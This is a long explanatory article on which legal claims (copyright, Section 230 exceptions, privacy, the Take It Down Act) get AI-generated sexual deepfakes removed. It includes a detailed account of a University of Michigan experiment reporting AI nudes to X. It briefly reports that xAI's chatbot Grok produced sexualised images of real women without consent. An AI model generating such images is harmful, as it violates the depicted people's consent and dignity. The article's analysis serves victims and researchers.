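# Which Legal Claims Get AI-Generated Abuse Taken Down: Copyright, Privacy, Publicity and Criminal Law

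## How a removal request works and why platforms obey some and not others

AI-generated abuse means images, video or audio made or altered with AI that depict a real person without consent and harm them. The person depicted can send an online service a removal request, which asks it to take the material down. The legal grounds for a request include copyright, privacy and data protection, a right to control the use of one's face and voice, and criminal or special removal statutes. The choice of ground matters because a platform may delete an image within a day when the request relies on copyright, but leave the same image up for weeks when the request relies on the platform's own rule against nudity.

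Suppose a woman posts a selfie on a social network. A stranger runs it through a nudification tool, an app or model that turns an ordinary photo into a fake nude, and posts the result on the same network. Another user copies it to a forum. A few days later, the forum page appears in search results for her name. The only genuine part of the picture is her own selfie, which matters a good deal when she asks for the picture to be removed.

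The woman is invented, but her situation is not unusual. In January 2026 strangers asked Kylie Brewer whether an OnlyFans account in her name was really hers. Harassers had filled it with nudes made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I’ve Ever Felt* (2026). In AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026), Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff, said she wanted to hide as Grok's sexualised pictures of her multiplied on X. The abuse of Breeze Liu began in 2020 with a real nude video that someone had recorded without her knowledge. Hundreds of deepfake versions followed, and at the peak more than 830 links led to the material, according to the Bend Bulletin's *How one deepfake revenge porn victim is changing the system* (2024).

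Lawyers class such pictures as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning nude or sexual images, real or fake, shared without the consent of the person shown. A sexual deepfake is NCII made or altered with AI. Many activists avoid the phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" falsely implies consent (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026).

AI-generated abuse also includes cloned voices and fake endorsements, but most of the evidence on removal concerns sexual images, partly because there are so many of them. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that from 2023 anyone with an internet connection and one photo could target any woman, and 404 Media cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in roughly two weeks around New Year 2026. Legislators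 have also written removal duties mainly for intimate images. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, with its 48-hour deadline, does not cover cloned voices, and a cloned voice on a phone call leaves no post to remove.

### Who can take the image down

Several parties could act on the woman's picture, and each controls a different piece of the problem.

| Who acts | What they can do | What stays online |
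|---|---|---|
| The poster | Delete the post | Every copy that others have made |
| The social network | Delete the post, suspend the account, block re-uploads to its own service | The forum copy |
| The search engine | Delist the forum page | The page itself, for anyone with the address |
| The forum's web host | Press the forum to delete the page, or cut the forum off | Copies elsewhere; the forum can also find a new host |
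| The forum's domain registrar | Disable the forum's address | The files, which can return under a new address |

Deletion removes the file from the service that stores it. Delisting removes a page from search results but leaves it on its own site. In July 2015, Microsoft began doing both in response to reports of "revenge porn", removing links from Bing and cutting off access to the content itself on OneDrive and Xbox Live, according to *How Microsoft is fighting revenge porn* (Lorenzetti, 2015). Microsoft noted that removing a search link does not remove the content from the internet. Delisting is still useful because search results can lead people directly to abusive material. Ding and colleagues report that the researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures, and a deepfake pornography site appeared on the first page in 99.69% of the searches that paired a name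 with "deepfake".

To block repeat uploads, the service keeps a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the image it deleted and compares new files against it, a technique known as hash matching. Some hashes still match after an image is resized or lightly edited, but none will match a new fake nude, which someone who still has the original selfie can make with an AI tool in minutes.

Hosts and other infrastructure companies can take an entire site offline. When Reddit banned its r/deepfakes community in February 2018, many members moved to a site called MrDeepFakes, which grew to more than 650,000 users. It closed in May 2025 after an unidentified service provider terminated its service and the site lost its data. The closure removed every image there at once, which a request about a single picture could not have done, but it depended on a company that the women shown on the site could not name.

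### Section 230, step by step

In the United States, whether any of these companies *must* act depends first on Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. Paragraph (c)(1) forbids courts to treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Paragraph (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, harassing or otherwise objectionable. Congress wanted services to filter, so it removed the legal risk of doing so. Together, the two paragraphs let the network take the woman's picture down without legal risk from the poster, or leave it up with little legal risk from her.

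The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) lists three conditions for the (c)(1) defence. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", which judges have read to cover social networks, search engines and web hosts. The claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the content must come from someone else.

Suppose the woman sues the network for invasion of privacy because it kept the picture up after she complained. She loses because the network meets all the conditions for immunity under Section 230. It is an interactive computer service, a stranger made the picture, and courts treat a decision not to remove a post as a publisher's decision. The result could differ if the network had helped to create what makes the picture unlawful, so X has a weaker defence where its own built-in chatbot generated the image.

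Her complaint does not change this analysis. One example is *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc* (2025), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A trafficker had blackmailed two boys, one of them 13 when the contact began, into producing sexual images, and a video of them appeared on Twitter. The judges were deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, so they took the boys' account as true. One boy reported the video and sent Twitter his identification, and his mother also reported it. Twitter eventually replied that it had reviewed the posts and found no violation of its policies. The posts drew over 150,000 views. Twitter removed them nine days after the first report, and only after the Department of Homeland Security had stepped in.

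The court nonetheless held that Section 230 barred every claim based on Twitter's failure to remove the video. It let the boys pursue two claims, that Twitter had made such material too hard to report and that it had failed to alert the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children promptly once it knew of the video. Twitter could meet both duties without removing any posts, so neither claim treats it as a publisher. On 18 May 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, according to Mealey's *High Court Won’t Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026).

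The shield also protects web hosts. Hollie Toups and 16 other women sued Texxxan.com, a site that published intimate photos without permission, and its web host, GoDaddy, for breach of privacy and negligence, Courthouse News reported. A trial judge let the claim against GoDaddy proceed, but a Texas appeals court reversed, leaving the women with a claim against the site itself. In *Revenge Porn Is Bad, But It's Not GoDaddy's Fault* (2014), a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman welcomed the reversal as the correction of a plain legal error, and he was probably right about the statute.

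### The exceptions, and why copyright was the strong claim

Section 230 has five exceptions, most of which do nothing for the woman with the selfie. One preserves the law on wiretapping and similar interception. Another, which Congress added in 2018, allows certain sex-trafficking claims, but the *Doe* judges held that a platform must itself take part in the trafficking, and that ignoring abuse material it knows about is not enough.

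Section 230's exception for state law preserves only laws that are consistent with Section 230, which is close to circular. States mostly punished the person who shares an image because Section 230 was "a major barrier" to making platforms liable, according to Reddick, Rohol and Currier Stoffel (2025) in *Congress Passes Take It Down Act*. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found 5 that explicitly target technology companies. Section 230 can also defeat state laws that do regulate platforms. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, blocked a Texas duty to monitor and filter harmful content for minors because Section 230 overrides it, according to Dinzeo (2026) in *Fifth Circuit revives parts of Texas youth online-safety law*.

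Section 230 also exempts federal criminal law, so platforms cannot use it as a defense against federal prosecution. But most courts still bar victims from bringing civil suits over the same crimes, according to the Congressional Research Service. Before May 2025, the exception did little for adults because no general federal crime covered publishing an adult's intimate images. The Take It Down Act created one. Congress also placed the Act in a part of communications law that Section 230 exempts, so Section 230 probably does not stop regulators from enforcing the removal deadline, as the lawyer Jeffrey Neuburger argued in Proskauer's *Take it Down Act Signed into Law* (2025).

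The remaining exception is for intellectual property, a term Congress did not define. Courts agree that it covers copyright and trademark but disagree over whether it covers the right of publicity, a person's mostly state-law right to control the use of their name, face or voice. The shield does not protect platforms from federal copyright claims.

The law a plaintiff sues under can determine whether Section 230 protects the platform, as a case against X showed in February 2026. Chief Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed a suit by a man who makes pornography for OnlyFans and several studios. The Volokh Conspiracy's *X and XXX (But No XX)* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces the core of the order. Someone had copied the man's videos to X, and he sued under the federal statute that lets people claim $150,000 when others disclose their intimate images. O'Connor found that the statute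 excludes commercial pornography of this kind and that Section 230 also barred the claim. The man argued that the videos were intellectual property. O'Connor rejected this because Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims depends on the law the plaintiff sues under, and a statute about consent to disclosure protects privacy "regardless who holds the copyright to the image". Section 230 would not have barred a copyright suit over the videos he had filmed himself, though that suit would still have had to succeed under copyright law.

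Before 2025, a woman in the United States who found a fake nude of herself online could file a privacy complaint, which a platform could ignore at little legal risk, or a copyright complaint, which was riskier to ignore. The safe harbour in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects a platform from copyright claims only if it meets certain conditions, including prompt removal after a proper notice. Section 230, which protects platforms from privacy claims, has no such condition. The copyright claim normally belongs to whoever took the original photo, so the woman could use that route if the photo was a selfie, but normally not if a friend took it. University of Michigan researchers reported AI-made nudes to X under both headings and concluded that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own stated policies, according to UMSI's *What does it take to get non-consensual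 nudity removed online*.

Liability may not be the only reason platforms obey some requests and not others. A copyright notice follows a standard form, and large platforms have spent years building systems to process it, while a privacy complaint about a nude requires a moderator to decide whether a stranger consented. Reddick and colleagues make a similar point about the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to weigh matters such as public concern and the expectation of privacy within 48 hours. Platforms also remove things they have no duty to remove, though they can stop doing so without legal consequence. Reddit acted in 2018 under public pressure, and Microsoft opened its reporting page without a court order.

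On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held, in lawsuits over social media addiction, that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued, as reported in Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). Platforms that fail to get a case dismissed can therefore no longer appeal immediately as of right. In Masnick and Beadon's *section 230* (2026), Techdirt's running file on the statute, Mike Masnick objected that early dismissal was the law's whole practical value, and that sites will now remove content to avoid the cost of litigation. He slightly overstates the loss, because trial judges can still dismiss cases early and can still permit an immediate appeal, as one did in *Doe*. But if he is right about the incentive, a weak privacy claim now puts some of the pressure on platforms that used to come from copyright claims.

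### Five questions and four measures

Five questions bring out the differences between one claim and another.

1. Who may file? Copyright belongs to the owner of the photograph, while a rule on intimate images usually belongs to the person shown or someone acting for them.
2. What must that person show? It may be authorship, lack of consent, harm, or only that the picture depicts them.
3. Who must act? A duty on social networks leaves the search engine and the forum's host untouched.
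4. What does ignoring the request cost? The answer runs from nothing at all, through damages and regulators' fines, to prosecution.
5. How fast does it work, both on paper and in practice?

Researchers and companies do not always measure removals the same way. The removal rate is the share of reported items that are gone by a stated time, and it means little without that time. For the boys' video, the rate was zero on the eighth day and 100% on the ninth. The rate also depends on which requests are counted, so a company that counts only those it accepted as valid will publish a higher rate than an auditor who counts every request sent.

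The hours-to-removal measure has a similar weakness. The clock may start when the person presses "submit" or when the platform decides that the request is complete, and an average over removed items leaves out those that were never removed. Reappearance is the return of the image, or an altered copy, on the same service or elsewhere. A platform that deletes images quickly but doesn't block re-uploads will have a high removal rate even if the images keep reappearing.

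The burden on the person filing is the hardest to count and the easiest to leave out. It includes filling out forms, providing identity documents, disclosing a real name to strangers, and finding and looking at every copy. At five minutes a form, reporting Liu's 830 links would take almost seventy hours.

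## Copyright notices

The woman with the selfie can start with copyright, the claim that platforms have had most reason to fear. In a DMCA notice, she has to identify a work she owns and a copy she did not authorise. It makes no difference whether the copy is fake, sexual or cruel. She can meet these requirements because she owns the selfie and the stranger made the fake nude from it. Many other people in her position own no work they could identify in a notice.

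### Section 512, from notice to reinstatement

Section 512 offers a safe harbour to four kinds of service: those that carry data, keep temporary copies of it, host what users upload, or link to material online. All but the carriers must respond to notices to keep their protection, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's public guide, *Section 512 of Title 17*. In the woman's case, this condition applies to the social network, the forum's web host and the search engine.

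She sends the notice to the agent whom the service has registered to receive such complaints. Under the statute itself, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, it must contain substantially the following:

1. her signature, on paper or electronic;
2. the work, here the selfie;
3. the infringing copy, with enough detail (usually a web address) for the service to find it;
4. her contact details;
5. a statement that she believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law has authorised the use;
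6. a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that she may act for the owner.

A victim can send a copyright notice without hiring a lawyer or registering her selfie first. The threat of perjury applies only to her claim that she is authorized to act for the copyright owner. For the claim that the fake infringes the selfie, she needs only a good-faith belief.

If she writes only that the picture is a fake of her and that she never agreed to it, her message has no effect under section 512 because it doesn't identify a copyrighted work. If she identifies the selfie, the fake and herself but forgets the sworn statement, the host has to try to get it from her before it can treat the notice as void.

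After a valid notice, the host must act "expeditiously". Congress did not define that as a number of hours, and the Copyright Office expects large services to act faster than small ones. The duty covers only the copies listed in the notice. If someone posts the picture again, the copyright owner must send another notice, and section 512 does not require the host to look for copies on its own.

The host then has to tell the poster about the removal, and he can send a counter-notice. In it he swears that he believes the removal was a mistake, gives his name, address and telephone number, and accepts the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The host forwards a copy to the woman and must put the picture back 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless she first reports that she has sued him. A host that skips these steps loses its protection against a suit by the poster.

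An anonymous harasser has reason not to file a counter-notice, because an honest one gives the woman his name and address. A former partner who doesn't mind being identified is more dangerous. His counter-notice can leave her less than three weeks to file a federal lawsuit, and the owner of a US work has to register the copyright before suing.

Section 512 also lets a copyright owner seek the poster's identity without suing anyone. She can ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena ordering the service to identify the poster. She must swear to use the information only to protect her copyright, which is awkward if she wants to take the name to the police.

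To stay in the safe harbour, a service must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", and must enforce it reasonably. Congress did not set a number of strikes, but a user who posts fakes of several women and receives several valid notices risks losing their account as well as having the pictures removed.

Under section 512(f), anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice is liable for damages, including legal costs, to anyone injured by it. The knowledge requirement protects someone who honestly misunderstands who owns a photograph, but it also makes the penalty hard to impose on anyone who can claim to have been confused.

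### What a platform risks by ignoring a notice

The Copyright Office describes every response to a takedown notice as voluntary, and a service that ignores one loses only the safe harbour for that item. Platforms have cared about losing it because of statutory damages, which a copyright owner can win without proving any loss. *Title 17, § 504* of the U.S. Code (2024) allows a court to award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Damages are counted per work, so a hundred copies of one selfie on one network count once.

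Statutory damages can be large when a claim covers many works. The photographer Michael Grecco's company sued Twitter, alleging that the platform had left up 111 pictures despite notices. The judge excluded 38 as too old. If Grecco had registered the other 73 in time and won on all of them, statutory damages would range from $54,750 to $10.95 million.

The woman with the selfie poses no such threat. Under *Registration as prerequisite to certain remedies for infringement*, a section of the U.S. Code, a court cannot award statutory damages or lawyers' fees unless the owner registered the work in time, which broadly means before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. Hardly anyone registers selfies. She could sue for her actual losses and the infringer's profits, but for a selfie these will usually come to almost nothing. Platforms fear studios, record companies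 and professional photographers, and she benefits because her notice goes into the same queue as theirs.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited the lawsuits those larger owners can threaten. Sony and other music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were downloading pirated music. The justices unanimously threw out the verdict, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. A company is now liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offers a service tailored to it, so knowing about the infringement is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, warned that internet providers now had little reason to keep complying with the DMCA.

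Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Mass Law Blog's *Why Bother With the DMCA?* takes the bleak view that any online provider may now ignore takedown notices so long as it does not encourage infringement. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, reply that Congress meant the safe harbours only to shelter services while judges worked out the rules on liability. They think the ruling was right for companies that merely carry data, but they concede that a host may now argue that it lacked the necessary intent even after a specific notice, and that a search engine's position may have become much like a carrier's.

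Six days after the Cox ruling, a federal judge in California let Grecco's claims against Twitter go ahead. She reasoned that leaving the pictures up after notice could make Twitter a direct infringer, which avoids the question of contributory infringement. Goldman doubts the ruling will last. In a blog post, *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026), he suggests that the Ninth Circuit could reverse every part of it, and he notes that another California court rejected a similar argument against YouTube in June. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) is more favorable to the Grecco ruling, on the grounds that Cox had made some effort against piracy, whereas Twitter allegedly did nothing about notices that named specific pictures.

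A platform can also be liable, whatever its intent, if it profits directly from infringement that it has the power to stop. Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* regards services other than internet providers as still at risk of this liability, and White & Case's *The Cox effect* advises online marketplaces to keep answering notices promptly. Large hosts will probably do so for now, since the notice systems already exist and the law is unsettled. Copyright is weaker against search engines. If linking to an infringing page carries no liability, Google delists pages voluntarily, and copyright loses much of its advantage over a privacy complaint in search results for the woman's name.

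### Who owns a fake

Copyright belongs to the person who made a work, and a person's face does not count as a work. The Copyright Office said in its 2024 report on digital replicas that copyright does not protect a person's identity in itself, as summarised by the law firm Keker, Van Nest & Peters (2024). Copying a photograph of someone may infringe copyright, but producing a new likeness of the same person does not. Whether a copyright notice is valid therefore depends on how the abuser made the picture.

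If a woman's selfie is nudified, she almost certainly owns the original photograph, because she took it. Copyright gives her the exclusive right to copy and adapt it, and a nudification tool does both. If the tool replaces her clothes but keeps her face, her pose, the light and the room, the result is plainly an altered copy of her picture. The article *Deepfakes Deep Claims* likewise concludes that the owner of an image copied to make a deepfake may sue for infringement. The woman can therefore send a valid notice that identifies the selfie as the work and the fake as the copy.

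Her copyright claim weakens as less of the photograph survives. Some tools keep only the face and generate everything else, so all that remains of the selfie is her features, which copyright does not protect, and perhaps its angle and lighting. A poster might also plead fair use, which permits some unauthorised uses such as comment and criticism, though a fake nude does not seem to comment on the selfie.

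**A nudified photograph taken by someone else.** The woman pictured cannot send a notice in her own right, because the friend, wedding photographer or school portrait studio normally owns the copyright in the original. The Copyright Office points people in her position to privacy, publicity or "revenge porn" laws. A friendly photographer who owns the copyright can authorise her to act as agent, and she can then truthfully sign the sworn statement. But some photographers are hard to trace, and some are the abuser. The copyright in a secret recording, like the one of Breeze Liu, ordinarily belongs to the person who made it.

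When someone puts a woman's face on a commercial porn video, the studio normally owns the copyright in the original film. The deepfake copies nearly all of that film, so the studio could send a strong takedown notice if it chose to. The performer whose body appears usually has no copyright in the film, and neither does the woman whose face was added. She might base a notice on the selfies used to train the software, but the finished video seldom reproduces any one of them, and a notice has to identify the work that was copied.

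Cindy Lee Garcia was in that position in a well-known case. She received about $500 to act in a low-budget film, *Desert Warrior*. The producer used five seconds of her performance in *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic video, and dubbed over her voice so that she seemed to ask whether Mohammed was a child molester. She received death threats and sued to have the film taken off YouTube, claiming copyright in her performance. A three-judge panel ruled for her, two to one, and ordered Google to remove the film.

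A larger group of Ninth Circuit judges reversed that order in *Garcia v. Google* (2015). They held that Garcia's five-second performance was not a separate work and that the film-makers, not Garcia, had recorded it. They accepted that the threats were serious but found the harm unrelated to her interests as an author. Loeb & Loeb's *Garcia v. Google Inc* (2015) quotes the central line, "a weak copyright claim cannot justify censorship in the guise of authorship". Judge Kozinski dissented. The woman in the face-swapped video is in a weaker position than Garcia, who had at least performed on camera.

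An abuser can make a nude that matches no existing picture by describing the woman to an image generator that can already depict her, or by training one on her photographs. The leading case on who owns such an image is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture that his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that a human being must be the author. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

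That refusal does not settle the question. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) points out that the Court could still take up human authorship in a later case. Thaler named no human co-author, so his case does not establish how much a person must contribute to count as the author. The answer hardly matters for the woman, because the abuser owns the fake if prompting a generator is authorship, and nobody owns it otherwise. Either way, her notice is unsound unless she can show that the output reproduces a particular photograph of hers.

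A copyright notice may work even if the sender doesn't own the copyright. X removed all 25 of the AI-made nudes that the UMSI researchers reported under copyright, which suggests that it does little to check ownership when a notice about a nude is well formed. A woman with no copyright claim can therefore often get the picture removed by filing a notice anyway, but she would be swearing to something false. The poster is unlikely to sue her, because he would have to come forward. Still, advice to file relies on nobody checking, since a platform that looked closely could reject the notice and she would have no copyright claim to fall back on.

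### How many people use it

In March 2024, WIRED analysed complaints published by Google and by Lumen, a research archive of takedown notices. It counted over 13,000 copyright complaints about deepfake pornography, covering nearly 30,000 web addresses, according to Candid.Technology's *Deepfake content surge sparks urgent action from Google*. By WIRED's count, Google delisted about 82% of the addresses.

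Those figures describe people who had, or said they had, a copyright to assert. The women affected include online creators and streamers, according to Candid.Technology. Someone who films herself for a living owns much of the material that deepfake makers use, and she may also be able to pay a company to file notices for her. A student whose classmate nudified a group photo would not appear in the data unless she or the photographer sent a notice. The 82% figure is therefore a fair guide to how Google treated the complaints it received, but it is little help in estimating how many of the people in deepfakes could get the same result. It also counts delisted pages, many of which may still be online.

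### Whether copyright should do this work

Legal scholars were debating the use of copyright against nonconsensual intimate images before deepfakes existed. Amanda Levendowski's *Using Copyright to Combat "Revenge Porn"* (2014) argued that most of these images were selfies, so most victims already owned the copyright. They could enforce it without waiting for new legislation, and Section 230 did not block their claims. This was a strong practical argument at the time, because most states had no law on the subject.

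It leaves out everyone who did not take the picture. Derek Bambauer's *Exposed*, published the same year, proposed closing that gap with a new legal right, modelled on copyright. People shown in intimate images could block distribution they had not agreed to, regardless of who took them. Following copyright's own logic, Bambauer argued that this protection would encourage people to make something they value, because fewer couples will make intimate pictures for each other if they cannot trust the pictures to stay private.

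Rebecca Tushnet answered him in *How Many Wrongs Make a Copyright?* She did not dispute the harm, but objected that copyright exists to get works made and circulated, while the victim wants a picture to disappear, and her injury is to her privacy and sexual autonomy. She warned that if copyright is stretched to cover that injury because it is the claim platforms obey, anyone with a grievance about speech will want the same extension. She preferred to address the abuse and platforms' immunity directly. The judges in *Garcia* reached a similar view the next year.

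Levendowski reasonably replies that a woman whose pictures are online now can't use a better statute that nobody has passed, so copyright can be the only tool that works even if it is the wrong one in principle. That argument became somewhat weaker in the United States once Congress gave victims their own right to have such images removed.

Sexual deepfakes undermine the arguments on both sides. Levendowski's case depends on the victim's intimate selfie, which an abuser who can generate a nude no longer needs. Bambauer's incentive argument depends on a couple choosing to make an intimate picture, but the woman in a deepfake made none. She will post fewer ordinary photographs as a result, but that is a strange reason to give her a copyright. A right against a fake has to rest on the harm it does to her, which seems to me to be Tushnet's point.

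A third possibility is to use the DMCA's notice procedure without its basis in copyright ownership. De Guzman (2023) proposed a federal statute on this model to hold platforms accountable for deepfake pornography. The person depicted would send the notice, whether or not they created the image. Congress adopted something close to this in the Take It Down Act.

### Names, addresses and false notices

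Section 512 requires a notice to include the sender's contact details, such as an address or telephone number. It neither requires nor forbids the host to pass these on to the poster, but platforms commonly forward the whole notice so that the poster can see what he is accused of. A woman who reports a fake may therefore be sending her legal name and home address to the man who made it. If she appears online under a stage name, or has moved to get away from an ex, this disclosure can harm her more than the picture does.

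A victim can keep her own address off the notice by appointing an agent, such as a lawyer or takedown company, to sign for her and supply its address. The German technology site heise online notes in *Study*, its report on the X experiment, that many victims cannot afford such a service. A friend or relative could act as agent for free, but their details would then go on the form.

The speed that helps the woman also helps people who want to suppress a true story. In April 2026 Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) described how a false complaint briefly removed an article about a dubious search-marketing firm. Ponsford (2026) reported in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* that by the end of June Google had delisted two stories from Press Gazette, a London trade paper for journalists, the second after a complaint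 about its reporting on a company called Clickout Media. Two weeks later his colleague Waugh (2026) reported in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* that Google was removing thousands of articles over spurious requests.

Helsinki Times (2026), an English-language newspaper in Finland, wrote in October that false claims had kept some of its articles, and those of affiliated sites, out of Google's results for months while its counter-notices sat in a queue. This is the newspaper's own account, but it is plausible because the statute sets no deadline for a search engine to restore someone else's page. The rule of 10 to 14 business days applies to hosts, which must restore what their own users uploaded. Southern (2026), in *Fake DMCA Complaints Keep Erasing Real Pages From Google*, warns site owners that a live page can vanish from search before anyone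 has resolved the dispute, and Montti (2026), in *Google's DMCA Crisis Is Disrupting The Web. It Will Only Get Worse*, expects the problem to continue.

Some wrongful notices are accidental. Companies that file in bulk for OnlyFans creators use software to find leaked material, and it makes mistakes. One of them, Takedowns AI, had Google delist an article about virtual therapists on Instagram, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Battle Between OnlyFans and Google*. These companies work for some of the same women whom deepfake makers target, and each careless notice gives Google a reason to distrust later ones.

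Google's most visible response has been a lawsuit it filed in California in November 2023, partly under Section 512(f). It accused two men in Vietnam of using dozens of accounts to file thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. Google has the lawyers to bring such a case, but Section 512(f) is of little use to a small newspaper that cannot identify the sender. The complaints of 2026 suggest that the lawsuit deterred few people.

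Google could stop many of the false notices by checking ownership before it delists anything. It would have to ask for proof, such as the original file or an identity document, and the woman with the selfie would have to supply it too. Her notice would take longer, and she would have to give strangers more personal information to get the picture out of the search results.

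## An experiment on X: the same images reported as copyright and as nudity

X seems not to have demanded that kind of proof in 2024, when a team of researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, sent it copyright notices for 25 AI-made nudes of women who did not exist. X removed all 25. The team also reported another 25 copies of the same pictures under X's rule against non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first described the experiment that September, and the University of Michigan School of Information listed the paper for the CSCW computing conference in October 2026. The experiment appears to be the only published test in which the same images were reported to the same platform under two different claims.

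### How the test worked

The researchers used a generative model to make five pictures, each of a different invented white woman in her twenties or thirties, nude from the waist up and with her face visible. A model can reproduce a real face from its training data, so they ran each picture through Google and Yandex reverse-image search and PimEyes, a face-search engine, and kept only those that matched nobody. They held race and age constant so that moderators' biases would not affect the comparison, but this means the results can't show whether X treats reports from other groups differently.

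They then opened ten X accounts within three days, with no profile photos or biographies, and had each follow 10 to 15 popular accounts about cooking, sports, photography or pets. Each new account posted all five pictures over two days, for a total of 50 posts, each with the hashtags "#porn", "#hot" and "#xxx". Five more accounts, one for each invented woman, reported the posts.

The researchers waited ten to twelve days after posting to give X time to find the pictures on its own, but it removed none. They then reported the 25 pictures on five of the accounts through X's form for non-consensual nudity. A week later they reported the 25 on the other five accounts through the copyright form. The form accepts several addresses at once, but the team filed a separate report for every post, hoping that different reviewers would handle them.

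In both messages, the sender asked X to remove the picture immediately and said she did not consent to the post. In the nudity report she wrote "This is a photo of me", and in the copyright report she claimed to own the copyright. The copyright message had to be longer because, in a pretest, X responded to a brief version by leaving the picture up and asking for more information. The researchers then added the formal statements that section 512 requires, including the one under penalty of perjury.

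In two other pretests, a visible watermark on the original photo did not speed up removal, and reporting one copy of a picture did not get a second copy removed, whether the same account or a different one had posted it.

### What X did

| | Copyright form | Nudity form |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25, against five accounts | 25, against five accounts |
| Filed | 17 to 19 days after posting | 10 to 12 days after posting |
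| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | 20.3 hours on average, from about 13 to 25 | None removed |
| Average views per post after three weeks | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| Consequences for the posting accounts | All five suspended for a time | None |

X also emailed each of the five suspended accounts a full copy of the copyright report, with the name and address of the supposed owner.

The accounts in the nudity group heard nothing from X, despite its written policy. X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2021), in force during the test, banned intimate images shared without consent, including pictures that put someone's face on another person's nude body. X promised to suspend the original poster "immediately and permanently", a much heavier penalty than the temporary suspension that followed a copyright notice.

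Twenty hours is quick for content moderation but not especially quick compared with how fast posts spread. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, simulated the spread of illegal posts and found that removal within hours cut the number of people exposed, while removal after the longer delays they measured on five large platforms did not. Li and colleagues cite research that online content peaks within about 30 hours. A woman who files on the first evening might get the picture removed before that peak. If she first hears of it on the third day, a copyright claim will still get it removed, but most of the people who were going to see it on X probably already have.

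### How many decisions X made

The strength of the 100% and 0% figures as evidence depends on how many separate decisions produced them.

Suppose first that all 50 reports were independent. If X removes a post reported as nudity with probability *p*, the chance that it removes none of 25 is (1 − *p*)^25. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.11, so at 95% confidence the true removal rate for nudity reports could be as high as about 11%. By the same calculation, the true rate for copyright reports could be as low as about 89%. If the type of report made no difference, the chance that all 25 removals would be among the 25 copyright reports is about one in 126 trillion.

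But the researchers assigned whole accounts to one form or the other, so the reports were not independent, and a cautious analyst would count ten accounts rather than 50 posts. There are 252 ways to pick five accounts out of ten. If the form made no difference, the chance that the five accounts that lost their pictures would be exactly the five in the copyright group is 1 in 252, or 0.4%. This calculation assumes that the researchers split the accounts at random. They don't mention doing so, but they describe making the accounts as alike as possible, so it probably matters little.

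Counting accounts barely weakens the conclusion that X treated the two groups differently, since 0.4% is far below the usual 5% threshold. But it makes the estimated removal rate for nudity reports much less certain, because zero removals out of five is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%.

The results can also be counted by woman. Li and colleagues noticed that X worked through the copyright reports in batches, and all the pictures of one woman disappeared within minutes of each other even though five different accounts had posted them. That makes the woman the natural unit. There were five women, and for each, copyright worked and the nudity report failed. If the two forms were equally likely to be the one that worked, the chance of it being copyright all five times would be 1 in 32, or about 3%.

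X may have made fewer than five decisions. The average wait was 24.2 hours for the first woman's pictures, then 22.6, 22.0, 19.4 and 13.3 hours for the next four. If the researchers filed the reports in that order over about half a day, one X employee reviewing them all in one session would produce the same steady decline. The researchers give the hours elapsed since each report but not the time of day, so there is no way to tell.

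The nudity result is harder to generalize from than the copyright result. All 25 reports may have gone unanswered for a single reason, such as a queue that nobody was working through that month or a filter that discarded every report with the same defect. Filing a hundred more would not have shown which. It is very unlikely that X handled the two kinds of report alike, but the 0% removal rate does not reliably predict how X would have responded to any particular woman who used the nudity form, even in 2024.

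### Other differences between the two groups

Li, the lead author, attributes the gap to legal pressure, but the two groups also differed in several other ways.

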